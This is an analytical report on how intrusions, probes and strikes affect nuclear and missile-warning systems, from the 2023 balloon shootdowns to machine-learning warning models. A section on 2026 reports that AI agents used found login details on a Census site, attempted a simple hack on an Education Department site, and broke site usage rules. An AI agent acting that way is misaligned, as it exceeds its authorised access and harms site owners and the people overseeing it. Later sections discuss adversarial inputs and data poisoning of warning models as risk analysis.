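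## Balloons, network intrusions and strikes on radars, 2018 to 2026

In late January and early February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across Alaska, Canada and the continental United States before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD made its radars more sensitive to small, slow objects. Between 10 and 12 February fighters shot down three more objects, all probably harmless balloons. The officers responsible explained the radar change to reporters within days, which makes the episode an unusually clear example of how an intrusion can change a warning system.

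American officials said China sent the balloon to spy. They did not show that China also wanted to see how NORAD would react, so the intrusion is not known to have been a probe.

### How NORAD changed its radar filters

Radars pick up birds, weather and balloons as well as aircraft, and software removes most of these echoes before an operator sees them. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, explained the filters at a Pentagon press briefing on 12 February 2023 (transcript published as *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*). Operators set "velocity gates" that hide anything moving below a chosen speed, and can also filter by altitude. A balloon drifts at wind speed, so a gate set to remove clutter can hide it too.

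After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted some radar gates to show smaller and slower objects. It also changed the gain, which is how strongly a radar amplifies faint echoes, according to a White House briefing carried by CNN (2023). In the simple threshold model, these changes correspond to lowering *t*.

The old settings had missed real intruders. VanHerck said that intelligence agencies had detected earlier Chinese balloons that NORAD missed, and he called NORAD's failure a "domain awareness gap", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Analysts had reconstructed some of those flights only afterwards.

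A reporter asked why NORAD had not adjusted the gates in August 2022, when the administration briefed Congress on the Chinese balloon programme. VanHerck answered that NORAD had not seen a need. Melissa Dalton, the assistant defense secretary, said that earlier balloons had not crossed the whole country and that analysts had understood much of the intelligence only in retrospect. Although the gap was already known, NORAD changed the gates only after an intrusion that everybody could see.

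### Three objects in three days

Ground radar detected the first object near Alaska on 9 February, and fighters shot it down the next day. Fighters shot down the second over Canada's Yukon Territory on 11 February. That afternoon NORAD picked up another radar contact about 70 miles north of Montana. F-15 fighters searched until dark and found nothing. The radar operators lost the contact, and civil air traffic control had never tracked it, so NORAD called it an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared farther east, heading toward Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the object detected near Montana but could not confirm it. On 12 February an F-16 shot down the later contact over Lake Huron.

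VanHerck judged that none of the objects could attack anything. The government shot them down because they might endanger airliners and because it could not rule out that they were being used to spy. VanHerck believed that NORAD, then almost 65 years old, had never used weapons against an object in American airspace before that month.

Four days later, Biden said the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response*, 2023). He said he had no evidence of a sudden rise in the number of objects in the sky, and that the military was seeing more of them partly because it had adjusted its radars.

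Later evidence supports Biden's statement that the objects were probably unrelated to China's spy balloon program. Popular Science's *Biden says flying objects likely not 'related to China's spy balloon program'* reported that the forecast winds would have carried one hobby balloon over the Yukon on the day of the shootdown there. It quoted Aviation Week's estimate that several dozen such balloons are aloft at any moment. Searchers found a module from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment on the shore of Lake Huron, but Canadian police described its link to the shootdown as uncertain in an email obtained by CTV News (*Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron*).

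The Pentagon did not release video of the Lake Huron shootdown until May 2026. *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a roughly round object with a line hanging below it, which bursts like a balloon. Sean Kirkpatrick, who led the Pentagon's office for unidentified objects in 2023, has said that all three objects were balloons. A Canadian general in NORAD was less definite about one of them, saying it belonged to "either research or a state actor".

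If all three objects were harmless, NORAD's new settings had produced three false alarms that ended in missile fire and, as far as the public record shows, no true alarm. The adjustment was not necessarily a mistake, because dozens of hobby balloons are aloft and Chinese ones cross only rarely, so most slow contacts will be harmless at any setting sensitive enough to show them. But NORAD also needed another way to tell which contacts were harmless, and pilots had trouble identifying them by sight. VanHerck said that it was very hard to describe such small, slow objects from a passing fighter. In a recording of the Lake Huron flight, one pilot says that he wouldn't really call the object a balloon, and later a pilot decides to call it one.

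Besides the changes to the radars, VanHerck mentioned a "heightened alert" among the people watching for such objects. The government had waited days to shoot down the Chinese balloon, until it was over water, but it shot down the unidentified objects much sooner. Dalton explained that they were smaller and flew at heights where they might endanger airliners. This record does not show how much of the rise in alarms came from the filters and how much from more watchful staff.

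Something similar may have happened in the Soviet Far East in 1983, when air defence failed to stop American aircraft over Zelenny and shot down a Korean airliner five months later. The American case is much better documented, and nobody died in it, perhaps partly because of the rules on who could order an attack. VanHerck could fire on his own authority only at an object that committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Otherwise he had to consult the government, and Biden gave the order himself.

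Before the adjustment, a rival could have concluded that slow objects passed unseen. Afterwards, it could have released cheap balloons to keep fighters busy and distract operators. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the threshold change was temporary, so a rival might also have waited for the old settings to return. Biden kept the new rules for dealing with unidentified objects secret to avoid giving enemies a "roadmap", but VanHerck had already explained publicly how the filters worked.

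However, these were air-defence radars, and NORAD had hours to identify a drifting object. Missile-warning crews use different sensors and have only minutes. Nothing in the officials' statements suggests that NORAD also made its missile warning more sensitive. The balloon incident shows that an intrusion can lower an alarm threshold in peacetime, but it is weak evidence of how much an intrusion would change a missile-warning crew's threshold.

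### Japan's withdrawn missile alerts

North Korean missile launches incidentally test Japan's warning system, and the government has only minutes to decide whether to send people to shelter. On 13 April 2023 it told residents of Hokkaido, a northern island of more than five million people, that a missile might fall nearby, then withdrew the warning. Flights and high-speed trains stopped for about half an hour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Issues and Corrects North Korea Missile Evacuation Alert*.

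Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno said the missile had vanished from Japanese radar immediately after detection, according to The African Mirror's *Japan says evacuation warning for North Korea missile was not a mistake*. Analysts therefore had very little of its track to predict its landing point from. A defence ministry spokesman said the landing point is uncertain in the first moments after any launch, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Japan defends cancelled missile alert sent to millions of residents* (2023). American officers had the same difficulty in March 1980, when the early track of a Soviet training missile seemed to threaten Alaska and Oregon.

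Matsuno denied that the alert was an error, because its purpose was to warn people of a possible danger. The missile was real, but the predicted threat to Hokkaido was false. His defence is reasonable for a public alert, since half an hour of needless disruption is better than failing to give a warning that could save lives. A nuclear command needs a higher threshold for acting on a warning, because responding to a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

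In January 2018 an emergency agency in Hawaii mistakenly warned of a missile attack, and the warning stood for more than 30 minutes. A few days later Japan's public broadcaster sent a mistaken alert about a North Korean missile and retracted it within minutes, according to MPR News' *Japan public TV sends mistaken North Korean missile alert* (2018). In its editorial *Concerns remain about Japan's emergency warning system* (2023), The Yomiuri Shimbun complained that the Japanese government's warning system had sent past messages to people outside the areas at risk. The government was already planning to revamp the system.

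Hirofumi Yoshimura, governor of Osaka, warned in The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Missile Alert Shakes Japan Again, False Alarm Sparks Accuracy Debate* that people would get used to alerts and lose their vigilance. His prediction fits laboratory research on trust after false alarms, but testing it would require a record of how many people took shelter at each successive alert. Even such a record would be weak evidence about warning officers, who have a duty to respond and can lose their posts if they don't.

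### Why spying on a warning network can look like an attack

A state can study a rival's warning system by breaking into the computers and communication links that carry its data, without sending an aircraft or a missile. But the rival may mistake the intrusion for the first step of an attack, since a state planning a surprise strike would want to blind the warning system beforehand.

James Acton (2018), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in the journal *International Security* why even a conventional war could lead to this kind of mistake. Many command and warning systems are dual-use, meaning that they serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An infrared satellite, for instance, can detect a short-range missile with an ordinary warhead as well as a nuclear one, so an enemy fighting a conventional war has a good military reason to attack the satellite.

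The victim sees only that it is losing its nuclear warning. It may conclude that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, a mechanism Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Even if it believes the enemy's aims are conventional, it may feel pressure to escalate. A state that hopes to limit the damage of a nuclear war needs working sensors and communications, and if it is losing them, it may decide to act while it still can. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window" and distinguishes both mechanisms from ordinary crisis instability.

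Spying on a network can cause the same fear before any damage is done. An intruder needs access to copy data, and the same access may later allow it to delete data, insert false tracks or shut a computer down. Gaining access takes time, so a state planning to disable a network in war would have to break in during peacetime. Defenders who find the intruder can see what it has copied, but often not what it intended to do next.

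Defenders who find an intruder in a warning network have reason to suspect preparation for an attack. Western governments accuse the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon of entering critical infrastructure to prepare for later attacks. Removing the intruder might not fully reassure the defenders, because they might have missed another way in.

A detected intrusion should worry a government in proportion to how much more common intrusions are before attacks than at other times. In another invented example, a government in a crisis puts the chance that its rival is preparing an attack at 10%, and a rival preparing one would break into the warning network 95% of the time. If a rival with no such plan would also break in half the time, finding an intruder raises that chance to only about 17%. If a rival with no such plan would break in only 5% of the time, the chance rises to about 68%.

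States have put up with so much espionage partly because they spy on each other constantly, so discovering a spy is weak evidence that war is coming. Lonergan's *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* gives further reasons for calm. Cyber operations are secret and the states behind them can plausibly deny them, which gives both governments room to avoid a public confrontation. Good access to a network is also valuable for intelligence, so a state may not want to lose it by using it for an attack.

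The book makes an exception for nuclear command, control and communications. Conventional and nuclear weapons share digital systems, so an operation against one may affect the other, and misreading it could have very serious consequences. The exception is narrow, but it covers missile-warning networks. The fact that governments tolerate spying on ministries and companies is therefore weak evidence that they would tolerate an intruder in those networks, especially in a crisis.

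States may also seem tolerant partly because they do not know they are being spied on. John Walker sold American naval cipher material to Moscow for years without causing a crisis, because the United States did not know. A spy who only copies data can hope to go unnoticed, but a state that wants to learn how a warning crew reacts has to make something appear on the crew's screen, and so gives up that secrecy.

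A spy copying files from a warning computer could crash it by accident, and the staff would see a sensor fail without explanation. By Blair's account, NORAD once treated such a failure during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack.

### Drone strikes on Russian early-warning radars in 2024

In May 2024 Ukraine attacked radars that watch for nuclear missiles aimed at Russia. On 23 May a drone hit the station at Armavir in southern Russia, which has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of about 6,000 kilometres. RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* (2024) reports that satellite images appeared to show serious damage to the radar buildings. Liang's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (2024) more cautiously reports damage to at least one radar antenna.

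Three days later a drone flew toward a Voronezh-M radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. A Ukrainian military intelligence official told RFE/RL that the drone had flown 1,800 kilometres and that the radar was its target. The Moscow Times could not verify the claim (*Ukraine Strikes Russian Early Warning System in Orenburg*, 2024). Anonymous Russian law enforcement sources said only that the drone might have been aimed at an unidentified "military site". The evidence of damage at Orsk is poor, unlike the good evidence from Armavir.

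Washington privately objected to Kyiv about the strikes. In *The Washington Post*'s *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations*, an unnamed American official said that the sites "have not been involved in supporting Russia’s war against Ukraine". He feared that Russia might think someone was targeting its ability to deter the United States. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia had used the radars to monitor Ukrainian military activity. The online defence publication The War Zone suggested that Ukraine struck the Armavir radar because it could track the American-made ATACMS missiles that Ukraine was firing.

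This case resembles the danger Acton had described six years earlier. If the Ukrainian official was right, the radars were dual-use and Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack them. Either way, Russia lost some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack. But Acton was mainly concerned with conventional strikes among the United States, Russia and China, and the attacker here was Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Russia might have blamed the United States for attacks that Washington did not want. By objecting in private and then speaking to a newspaper, American officials may have been trying to reassure Moscow as well as restrain Kyiv.

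The timing added to the risk. *US concerned about drone strike on Russia's over-the-horizon radar* (Pohorilov, 2024) reports that the White House was then considering whether to lift limits on Ukraine's use of American weapons against targets inside Russia. A Russian officer could have seen the damaged radar and the possible policy change as parts of one American plan.

Russian officials did not immediately confirm the Orsk attack, and Russia did not respond to either strike with nuclear weapons. Ukrinform's *Satellite images show scale of destruction following strike* repeated The War Zone's warning that the Armavir attack could bring a nuclear response. The warning had some basis, because Russian doctrine allows nuclear use before any missile has landed, and early-warning radars supply part of the data for that decision. Damage to one makes it harder for Russia to confirm or dismiss an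 alarm in that radar's sector. But Ukrinform counts at least ten Voronezh systems on Russia's southern and western borders, so neither strike could have disabled the whole network.

Damage to a warning radar thus does not automatically lead to nuclear escalation. But Russia's restraint in 2024 is little evidence that it would react calmly to a peacetime probe, because it was already fighting Ukraine and knew who had attacked and why. In peacetime, an unexplained drone strike on the same radar would have no such obvious motive, and Russia would first suspect the nuclear-armed states that could benefit from blinding it. A probe that damaged nothing would be less provocative, but Russia might also find it harder to explain.

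### AI agents on American government websites in 2026

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on the internet with little supervision, had used US government websites in ways the company had not expected. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported further incidents from its own investigation. The table combines details from Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

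| System | Reported activity | Who links it to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission | Agents read public information and shared some of it on another site | OpenAI |
| Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department | An agent reached public data with login details it had found online | OpenAI |
| Education Department, website of the civil rights office | A simple hacking attempt failed | Transluce; OpenAI was still investigating |
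| Justice Department, Commerce Department and state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York | Agents used sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke usage rules | Transluce, which could not clearly attribute all of it |
| A City of Chicago website | OpenAI's technology retrieved public information | City officials, whom OpenAI had informed |

None of these is a military network or a missile-warning system. OpenAI said that none of the incidents was a breach and that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research. The Education Department found no effect on its website or databases.

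The incidents matter here because OpenAI needed a long review to find out what its own agents had done. It learned of a June intrusion into an Australian health website only in August. The incidents are commonly called "probes", which implies a purpose that the evidence does not support. An agent that tries borrowed login details to answer a research question may leave the same traces in a server's records as one that a government sent to test the server's defences.

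After finding an intruder, a government would normally ask the suspected owner for an explanation. An owner in OpenAI's position might honestly answer that it did not yet know. By Lonergan's reasoning about deniability, such an answer could calm a dispute because it gives both sides a reason to wait. But the other government would have to believe the answer, and if the intruder were caught on a missile-warning network during a crisis, there might be no time for a review that takes weeks.

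## Probing a machine-learning warning model

Engineers are beginning to build missile-warning software that learns from examples. A rival could probe this software much as American aircraft probed Soviet radars in the early 1980s. Both sides would find the results harder to interpret, because engineers often cannot tell in advance how a learned model will treat an event unlike its training examples. No Cold War probe tested such software, so analysts have to infer the risk from how learned models generally behave. The risk also depends on how much warning crews rely on the software.

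### What is in service and what is planned

The American warning system is semi-automated. According to Agahi, software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the data and judge the threat. The Space Force is replacing the ground software in stages through a programme called FORGE. A warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data processing for missile-warning operations on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that by early 2027 FORGE should also support the squadron that keeps the round-the-clock watch. This official description does not mention machine learning. The Space Force may not publicise every method it uses, but new warning software is not evidence that a machine-learning model now judges launches.

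Northrop's filter for false missile tracks is a purpose-built machine-learning model. Agahi describes it as in development in 2024. It reportedly cut false tracks by 80%, but that does not establish how much duty crews now rely on it.

The Pentagon's declared plans go further. Its Defense Innovation Unit gave companies until 24 September 2026 to propose software that would find patterns human analysts miss and predict how threats will behave. According to Military Times, the alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". An analyst might approve each alert, or supervise and step in only if something looked wrong, or the software might send alerts straight to other machines. This is only a request for proposals, and it covers space and missile threats in general, not decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic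 Command, also listed "integrating artificial intelligence" among the modernisation efforts under way, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, which could mean anything from office work to warning.

Experts disagree about how quickly AI is entering nuclear operations. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says nuclear-armed states are "rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear weapons operations" (Arms Control Association, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, 2026). Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think such work at the Pentagon is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office functions. Their judgement is more specific and fits the record of FORGE better, although Kimball was writing about all the nuclear powers. But intelligence analysis can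 also affect warning. NORAD's old rule, as Blair described it, gave intelligence about a likely attack the same weight as a sensor, so a machine-learning model that analyses intelligence could influence a warning without processing a missile track.

Other uses are still proposals or sales claims. Agahi suggests that software could compare a launch's heat pattern with known ones, which the American system already did in 1980 without machine learning. She also suggests that it could spot faulty sensors. That would be useful, but it would not have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, which was in NORAD's message equipment.

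Rhombus Power sells software that forecasts military action, possibly including missile launches. It made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. The figures do not show how many of the 7,000 errors were false alarms and how many were missed events. Rhombus says it helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation.

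### From the probe to the prober's conclusion

A probe starts with a stimulus, such as an aircraft or a missile. Sensors record only part of it, for instance its heat or radar echo. The model turns the readings into a score, and staff see an alert if the score passes a threshold. They compare the alert with other sensors and with what they know about the political situation. If they take it seriously, radars may switch on, crews may run to their aircraft or an airborne command post may take off. The prober observes what it can of this reaction and tries to infer what caused it.

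The probing side therefore learns about the whole chain and only indirectly about the model. If a command aircraft takes off, the model may have given a high score, or a nervous officer may have overruled a low one. If nothing visible happens, the model may have discarded the track, or staff may have recognised the probe and deliberately not reacted. American officers faced the same ambiguity after the 1981 North Atlantic exercise.

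A learned model is harder for the defender to check than a rule-based program. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note that nuclear forces have used rule-based automation for decades. People write the rules, so an engineer can check which rule an event would meet. A deep neural network, the type of learned model behind much recent progress, contains no such list of rules. A prober might discover how the model treats an unusual event before the defender has tested it.

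### Why informative probes are dangerous

Information theory offers a way to measure what a probe teaches. Its unit is the bit, the amount a person learns from seeing how a fair coin landed. If the prober thinks a probe will cause an alarm with probability *p*, then seeing whether it does yields on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

| Chance of an alarm | Average information |
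|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

A state learns nothing from a probe that the defender is certain to ignore. It learns more as the chance of an alarm rises toward one half, and less as the chance rises further. A state that only wants to learn therefore has no reason to imitate an all-out attack.

These figures are upper limits on what the prober learns about the alarm threshold. If tired crews react at random to the same event, the result may be as unpredictable as a coin toss but still reveal little about the threshold.

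The probabilities in the table also describe the prober's uncertainty, which may differ from the defender's. A state that knows almost nothing about a rival's system might give even odds to an event that any crew would dismiss at once, so its early probes could be informative without being very dangerous. But as it learns, the only responses it still can't predict are those to events close to the real threshold, which the defender's staff will also find hard to judge. To keep learning, it has to choose probes that are more and more ambiguous to them.

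### Confident scores for unfamiliar events

Horowitz and colleagues warn that an adversary can design false data that a deep neural network misidentifies with high confidence. Training the network on such examples helped somewhat, but there was no known complete solution in 2019. A model can also give a misleading score to a probe that was not designed to fool it.

The simple threshold model, with harmless events averaging 0 and attacks 3, can show why. Suppose that engineers train a model on equal numbers of both and it learns to compare the two possibilities correctly. For an event with score *x*, it then puts the probability of an attack at

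1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.5 − 3*x*)).

The model gives an event halfway between the two averages a 50% probability of being an attack, and gives a typical attack 98.9%. An event that scores 6 gets 99.9999%, although only about one attack in 740 would score that high. A careful analyst would suspect that such an event was something else, because it is very unlike the attacks in the training data. The model can't allow for this because it has only two categories, attack and harmless event. For the same reason, it would give an event scoring −3 an almost 100% probability of being harmless, although hardly any harmless events score that low.

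Engineers can add a check that withholds the model's score for any event very different from all the training examples and passes the event to a person. But because much of the training data would be simulated, a strict check might also withhold scores for real launches that differ from the simulated ones.

A confident high score could lead a president to act early because it would reach the first briefing before the radar data did. An adviser told that the software reports 99.9999% confidence in an attack may see no point in using the remaining minutes to wait for the radar. If the model instead gives an unfamiliar weapon a confident low score, the radar may provide the first sign of a real attack, leaving the president less time to decide.

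### Retraining on probes

Engineers have to update warning software as sensors and weapons change. The Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era warning programme and is preparing to field new ones (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). A model trained on recordings from the old satellites would have to adapt to different readings.

Some of the training data could eventually come from live events. The Defense Innovation Unit complained that existing tools struggle to keep threat models current. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes a planned missile interceptor that is meant to keep learning from flight and sensor data, though this is the manufacturer's aim for guidance software, not for a warning model. Neither statement mentions training on suspected probes. But if engineers retrain a warning model on live events,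 they will have to decide how to label any probes among them.

Neither "attack" nor "no attack" is the right label for a probe, because it ends harmlessly but the probing state meant it to resemble the start of an attack. Suppose, in the same simple model, that the alarm threshold is 2 and probe scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| How engineers treat the probes | New threshold | False alarms from ordinary events | Missed attacks |
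|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2.00 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Label them harmless | 2.82 | 0.2% | 43% |
| Label them hostile | 1.37 | 8.5% | 5% |

In the second row, probes make up a tenth of the examples labelled harmless, and engineers raise the threshold so that still only 2.3% of those examples cause an alarm. In the third row, probes make up half of the examples labelled hostile. The share is higher because no nuclear attacks have been recorded, so the other hostile examples would be simulations. Engineers lower the threshold to keep detecting the same share of hostile examples. A real model would also change how it weighs different measurements, which this calculation leaves out.

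The harmless label is tempting because it almost eliminates alarms from ordinary events, and nothing in peacetime reveals that the model would now miss 43% of attacks. Horowitz and colleagues describe "data poisoning", in which an adversary manipulates training data so that a model learns the wrong thing. A probing state could have this effect without intending it. If the defender discovered the problem during a crisis, its leaders would know that the model might not warn them of an attack, and they might disperse forces or consider striking on weaker evidence.

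The hostile label pressures leaders more directly. More false alarms would reach the staff, and in a crisis they would arrive when leaders already expected an attack.

How serious this is depends on what the model estimates. A filter like Northrop's estimates whether an object is a missile. If the probe is a missile, that label is correct whatever the probe's purpose, and retraining does no damage. The difficulty arises when a model judges whether a launch is hostile. Agahi similarly writes that software may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context to tell whether one is a genuine threat. Labeling probes separately would help only if they looked different from attacks, but the most informative probes look like attacks.

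### When a rival has mapped the model

A state has mapped a model when it can predict fairly well which events will cause an alarm. The defender might learn that its model has been mapped from a defector, stolen files or a pattern in past probes.

Suppose a government in a crisis puts the chance of an attack at 10%. Its model detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is no attack. By Bayes' rule, silence from the model lowers the chance of an attack to about 0.1%, and an alarm raises it to 99%. Now the government learns that its rival has mapped the model. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival could attack without causing an alarm, and a 5% chance that the rival would deliberately cause an alarm without attacking. Silence now lowers the chance of an attack only to 2.4%, and an alarm raises it only to 63%.

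The model has not changed, and it may work as well as ever against anyone else. But on almost every day of a crisis a warning system gives no warning, and after the discovery, the absence of a warning leaves leaders with more than twenty times as much reason to fear an attack as before. They feel pressure to act early because the next warning may never arrive, and Acton's damage-limitation window creates a similar pressure.

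A government can withstand such probing better if it expects enough of its forces to survive a first strike. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that are more confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. That confidence would also let them wait when they doubted their warning systems. A state that fears losing its forces and leaders in the first minutes of an attack has more reason to automate, and more reason to panic if it finds that a rival understands the automation.

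### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

The most dangerous arrangement would be one in which a warning model triggers a launch without human review. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed two samples of the British public and one sample of members of Parliament to test how people respond when a rival threatens to use such a system.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one variant of this threat, Putin would make the final decision, and in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public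 read one variant, while the members of Parliament read both in random order.

| Effect of automation compared with a human decision | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | Parliament, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Reluctance to use missiles or aircraft | Higher: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Not significantly higher | Higher: support about 9 points lower |
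| Estimated risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

For the second public survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the difference. Explicit threats had an effect even without automation. In the first survey, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat.

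The members of Parliament did not find the automated threat more believable, but they were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their own estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought an automated threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

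The surveys suggest that a state might gain something by automating a launch, or by claiming to have done so, though they measured reactions to a threat and not to a misread probe. Schwartz and Horowitz note that such a claim would be extremely hard to verify and that states would have an incentive to bluff. A rival would then badly want to know whether the system existed, and a probe to find out could set it off. The Soviet system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand was less exposed to this danger because it required signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and a break in contact with the leadership, and a probe that only resembled an incoming missile would not have met those conditions. Once they were met, the system passed authority to an officer in a bunker.

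Schwartz and Horowitz also cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. Many groups that could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Players in a game face no real consequences, but a government that discovered its warning model had been mapped could not rule out that a rival would use that knowledge.

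### Over-reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's conclusion without checking it enough. If the next officer in Petrov's position has this bias, he may doubt the computer too late. The latest writing on this danger relies more on argument than on measurement.

John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warned that combining data with AI "may create false confidence" in the information leaders use for nuclear-related decisions, according to the Arms Control Association. Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a sign of what can happen when staff do not verify the intelligence behind AI assessments. Bad intelligence can lead to the same mistake without AI, so the strike is evidence of automation bias only if someone accepted a computer's recommendation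 they would otherwise have questioned.

Horowitz thinks automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. This is plausible for analysts who soon learn whether the software was right. But warning crews may see their software correctly report no attack every day for years, which could teach them to trust such reports even if the software would miss a real attack.

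The laboratory evidence on over-reliance is also mixed. In the 2025 experiments with the collision-avoidance aid Caskade, participants followed its advice less on difficult problems. A warning crew might therefore trust the model in routine cases and reject it in the unusual one that matters.

### How well the objections hold up

A state can stage few realistic probes, because missile launches are expensive and many countries can observe them, so frequent repetition would be noticed. This greatly weakens the retraining argument for models at the start of the warning chain. The American system handles more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, so 24 probes a year would be about 0.03% of events. In the simple model, labelling so few probes harmless would leave the share of attacks missed at about 15.9%. A model trained only on the cases that staff found worrying would be more exposed.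 Officers discussed possible threats at a rate of about 98 a year in 1979 and early 1980, and at that rate 24 added probes would make up about a fifth of the cases.

Because a state can present so few stimuli to a model, it is also more likely to use espionage to learn how the model responds. Moscow learned more about the American Navy from John Walker's cipher material than it could have by watching a few ships react. A defender might therefore stop trusting its model after a spy scandal, even if nobody had ever probed it.

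Reactions are often hard to see, since a model's score has no visible effect by itself. Suppose a probe has an even chance of causing an alarm and the prober notices only half of the alarms. The prober then learns 0.31 bits per probe, instead of the 1 bit it would learn if it noticed every alarm. This protects the defender's secrets, but it may not make probing safer. The prober needs more probes to learn the same amount, and when it sees no reaction, there is still a one-in-three chance that the probe caused an alarm. It may conclude that the probe was harmless when the other side is already preparing its forces, much as Western analysts in November 1983 attributed a halt in Soviet flights to a holiday.

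A further objection is that software keeps changing. Sodders quotes the officer in charge of FORGE as saying that "by design we should never be done", because the system has to keep taking in data from new sensors. Frequent updates would make a rival's map of the model outdated. They would protect the defender best if the rival knew about them, because a rival that trusted an old map could badly misjudge how a new version would react. Crews would also have less experience with each version, and if engineers rushed out a new model during a crisis, its errors would be largely unknown.

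Human judgement is a stronger safeguard. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that there are no training data on fighting nuclear wars, that governments have promised to keep humans in control, and that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine would start a war by itself, but they are less reassuring about a warning model, which shapes the information leaders use to make that decision. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* similarly argues that a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't address several dangerous uses of AI in nuclear command. Staff review only the alerts that reach them, so they can reject a false alarm but can't easily recover a real missile track that the model has discarded.

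A second sensor can provide an independent check if its data reach the staff separately. FORGE is meant to compare satellite detections with ground radar, which should improve accuracy when one sensor makes a mistake. But if a single program combines all the data, an error in that program can affect the data from both sensors. In June 1980, conflicting displays at different command posts helped officers recognise that the missiles on their screens were not real. They would not have had that clue if every post had received the same combined picture. Crews would keep much of this protection if they could still see the uncombined data and had practised using them.

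A state that probes a rival and sees a fast, competent response may decide that a surprise attack would fail, which is one reason some officers might not mind being probed. But if the prober sees no reaction, it may think an attack has a better chance, even if the model worked perfectly and the staff chose to stay quiet. The defender may also respond badly. Soviet air defence failed to stop the American aircraft over Zelenny in 1983, and that failure reportedly put it on alert for months before it shot down the Korean airliner.

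## Launch notices and rules against interference, 1971 to 2026

No public agreement between nuclear-armed states forbids one of them to provoke another's warning system and watch the response. Some existing rules require states to announce missile launches, some restrict interference with satellites or command networks, and others give governments a fast way to ask what an alarm means. These rules restrict probing only when it involves an activity they regulate.

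| Agreement | Main duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 US-Soviet accidents agreement | Report "signs of interference" with missile warning; announce launches "in the direction of the other Party" | No end date |
| 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea | No simulated attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft at sea | Renews automatically |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian arms treaties from 1972 | No interference with "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites | Last strategic arms treaty expired in February 2026 |
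| 1976 protocol on emergency messages | Answer coded requests for an explanation | Tied to the 1971 agreement |
| 1987 risk reduction centres | Keep a link open for notices | No end date |
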